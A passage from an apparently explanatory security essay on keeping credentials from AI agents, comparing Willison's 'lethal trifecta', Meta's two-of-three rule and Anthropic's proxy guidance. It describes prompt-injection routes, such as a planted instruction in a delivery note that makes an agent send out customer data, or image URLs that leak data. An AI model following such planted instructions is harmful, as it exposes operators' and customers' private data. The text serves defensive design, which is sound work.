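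The manager's agent should therefore use a custom tool that reads and drafts messages automatically but sends them only after approval. If nobody is available to approve, the agent should leave the drafts for later.

### Reading a production database

Suppose an analyst uses an agent to answer questions from a production database, such as how many customers in Lyon cancelled last month. The credential may look fairly harmless. The operator can create a read-only database user, and some cloud databases accept login tokens that expire within minutes. If the database accepts connections only from the company's network, a thief elsewhere can't use a stolen password directly. On these facts, the agent could hold the credential.

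Tool power can be high even though the agent only reads data, because one permitted query could return every customer's name and address. This data enters the sandbox whether the password is there or in a proxy. OpenAI discusses a similar agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before the agent sends a reply "does not undo the sensitive read", and the data could still leave by another permitted route.

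Even an internal database can contain untrusted content, because customers write some of what it stores, including names, delivery notes and complaints. An attacker could put an instruction in a delivery note. If an agent reads and follows it in a sandbox with an open network, the agent could send the customer table anywhere.

Closing the sandbox's network doesn't prevent every data leak. Willison notes that an agent can leak data through an image that loads or a link the user clicks. For example, the agent's answer might include an image whose web address contains customer details. When the analyst's browser loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. The browser runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's network rules don't apply to it.

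Most databases don't use HTTP, so a header-adding proxy can't serve them. A custom tool can, and it can limit the agent to a few queries, such as the number of cancellations by city and month. It should return totals instead of customer records, and leave out groups so small that a total would identify someone.

If the analyst needs to ask questions that nobody anticipated, the operator can give the agent a copy of the database without names, contact details or free text. The sandbox should have no other network access, and the program that displays the answers should not load images or links from them. It then matters little whether the agent can read the copy's password. Keeping the credential away from the agent is essential but not enough for email, while the database is protected mainly by restricting the queries and the ways data can leave.

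### What the published rules decide

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent find private data and send it out. Willison advises people who connect tools from different makers to avoid the combination entirely.

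He gives GitHub's MCP server as an example of a single tool that supplied all three features of the trifecta. It could read both private repositories and public issues, which an attacker can write, and it could create pull requests that exposed private data.

The trifecta helps a user decide which tools to combine, but it doesn't help them decide where to keep a credential. An agent behind a credential-holding proxy can still have all three features. The proxy removes one of them only if the credential is the only private data the agent can reach, as with an agent that searches the public web and whose only secret is its search key.

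The trifecta also covers only the theft of data. An attacker can make an agent delete a repository without having any way to get data out. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this gap and welcomes Meta's rule because it also covers changes.

Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
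- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta describes three ways to apply the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without sensitive data, which removes B. Or it could send only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft, which restricts C. For the manager's inbox, only the last option preserves most of the assistant's value.

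Meta's rule is most useful for deciding when an agent needs supervision. It allows an agent to change properties during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent could research a problem on the open web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. An instruction from the web might still distort the agent's answer, but it couldn't make the agent send internal data out.

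An agent can satisfy the rule and still do serious damage. In one of Meta's examples, an internal coding agent can change production systems without asking a person each time, and Meta removes A by filtering the agent's material by author. This reduces the risk of planted instructions, but the agent could still delete a production database by mistake. Meta notes that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to established principles such as least privilege.

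In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to a Meta diagram that marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. He argued that this combination can cause harm even without access to private data or systems. Meta's definition of B partly answers the objection because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent that can damage something important already has B. But the operator has to decide which systems are sensitive, and if they overlook one, an unsafe agent appears to satisfy the rule.

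Both rules assume that nobody can reliably filter out prompt injections. As evidence, Willison cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025). The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules), using attacks adapted to each defence instead of a fixed set of prompts. Most of the defences were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a filter as proof that the agent's content is trustworthy.

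Anthropic's two conditions for using a proxy, that a deployment serves several customers or handles untrusted content, help an operator decide whether to build one for the whole deployment. They don't distinguish between a capped model key and a database administrator's password in the same deployment, or between a tool that reads tickets and one that deletes them.

The conditions are also hard to apply to a developer working alone, whom Anthropic treats as a different case. Developers often run agents on other people's repositories, and Anthropic's example of a prompt injection is a repository's README file. Under the condition about untrusted content, many of these developers would therefore benefit from a proxy too. Elsewhere in the guide, Anthropic calls the proxy the recommended approach without repeating either condition.

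None of the three rules covers all five questions. Willison and Meta deal with which capabilities an agent may combine, while Anthropic deals with where to keep credentials. An operator who follows only Anthropic's advice may hide the mailbox token and still let a stranger control what the agent emails. One who follows only Meta's rule may require approval for every email but leave the mailbox token where a script can steal it.

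### A proxy for every credential

Some security specialists would skip most of this judgement and put every credential behind a proxy. Posta recommends the proxy as the primary approach for most enterprises, and Desai's rule is that an agent should never hold credentials.

Their position has a good deal in its favour. First, people misjudge how sensitive a credential is. They may not know everything it authorises or, as Maiti's audit suggests, where it is. Even a correct judgement can become wrong later, for example when someone raises the spending cap on a model key or copies customer data into a test account to reproduce a bug. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to write. None of these changes would prompt anyone to reconsider a key that has been in the sandbox for months.

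An agent's access also tends to grow. An agent that starts by sorting issues may later get permission to close them, then to change code. Each new permission increases the damage someone could do by stealing a token kept in the sandbox. Keeping the token in a proxy from the start means nobody has to notice when it becomes too dangerous for the agent to hold.

A rule without exceptions is easier to enforce. An automatic search of a sandbox can then report a fault for every real key it recognises. With exceptions, the search needs a list of permitted keys, which someone has to keep correct. Desai suggests making the rule a condition of buying any agent product, as companies already do with secure password storage.

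Supporters of such a rule say it is still needed when tokens are short-lived. Infisical, which sells tools for managing secrets, and Posta both object that these tokens can still leak. Posta adds that an agent may give its key away without any attack, simply because it is trying to get help with a task, which it can't do if it never had the key.

Anthropic's version of Claude for Slack channels shows how a default proxy can work. According to Anthropic, the sandbox holds no credentials, and every outgoing request passes through a proxy. If a request matches a credential rule, the proxy attaches the credential. If it matches only the list of permitted hosts, the proxy sends it without a credential, and it blocks all other requests. An administrator can limit a credential to one host, one group of paths or read-only methods, but never has to decide whether the credential is safe to put in the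 sandbox. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* cites Anthropic, Vercel and Cloudflare as evidence that the industry is moving towards this approach.

Posta, Desai and Infisical all have products to sell, and none of them compares losses from using a proxy by default with losses from deciding case by case. Their reasoning about human error is still persuasive, because it doesn't depend on their products.

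A proxy also has to be worth its cost. If a stolen key can cost its owner at most €20 a month, an hour of engineering time on a proxy probably costs more than the theft would. The operator then has to maintain the proxy and accept the security risks it adds. Hartman claims that a home user with one agent benefits from the same broker design as a large company. That is plausible if the software is free and already works, but much less so if the user has to install certificates and maintain another server to protect one capped key.

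Requiring a proxy for every service would also require exceptions, because databases, programs with pinned certificates and browser logins often don't work with a proxy that adds headers. Someone would have to decide how to handle each. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. For example, an employee who can't get the company's agent to work with the proxy might paste a password into a different agent.

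The rule also doesn't address what the agent is allowed to do. An agent steered by untrusted content can misuse every service behind its proxy, even though it never sees the keys. A default proxy could make access grow faster, because adding a service to a running proxy is easy and looks safe when the key stays hidden. The questions about operations and untrusted content therefore still need answers under a default proxy.

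The better choice depends largely on whether the operator already has a proxy. An operator that runs one, or whose sandboxes include one, should use it by default for every HTTP service that works with it. This adds little overhead, and staff can spend their time deciding what the agent may do instead of estimating how valuable each key would be to a thief.

An operator without a proxy can reasonably make exceptions for low-value keys and narrow tokens. Each exception should have a written condition, such as "this key has a €20 cap and opens no files", so that someone else can check whether it still holds. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, access to data or autonomy, or moves to a different environment. An operator who is unlikely to carry out those reviews should choose the proxy, because leaving a key in the sandbox is reasonable only if someone will notice when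 the condition no longer holds.
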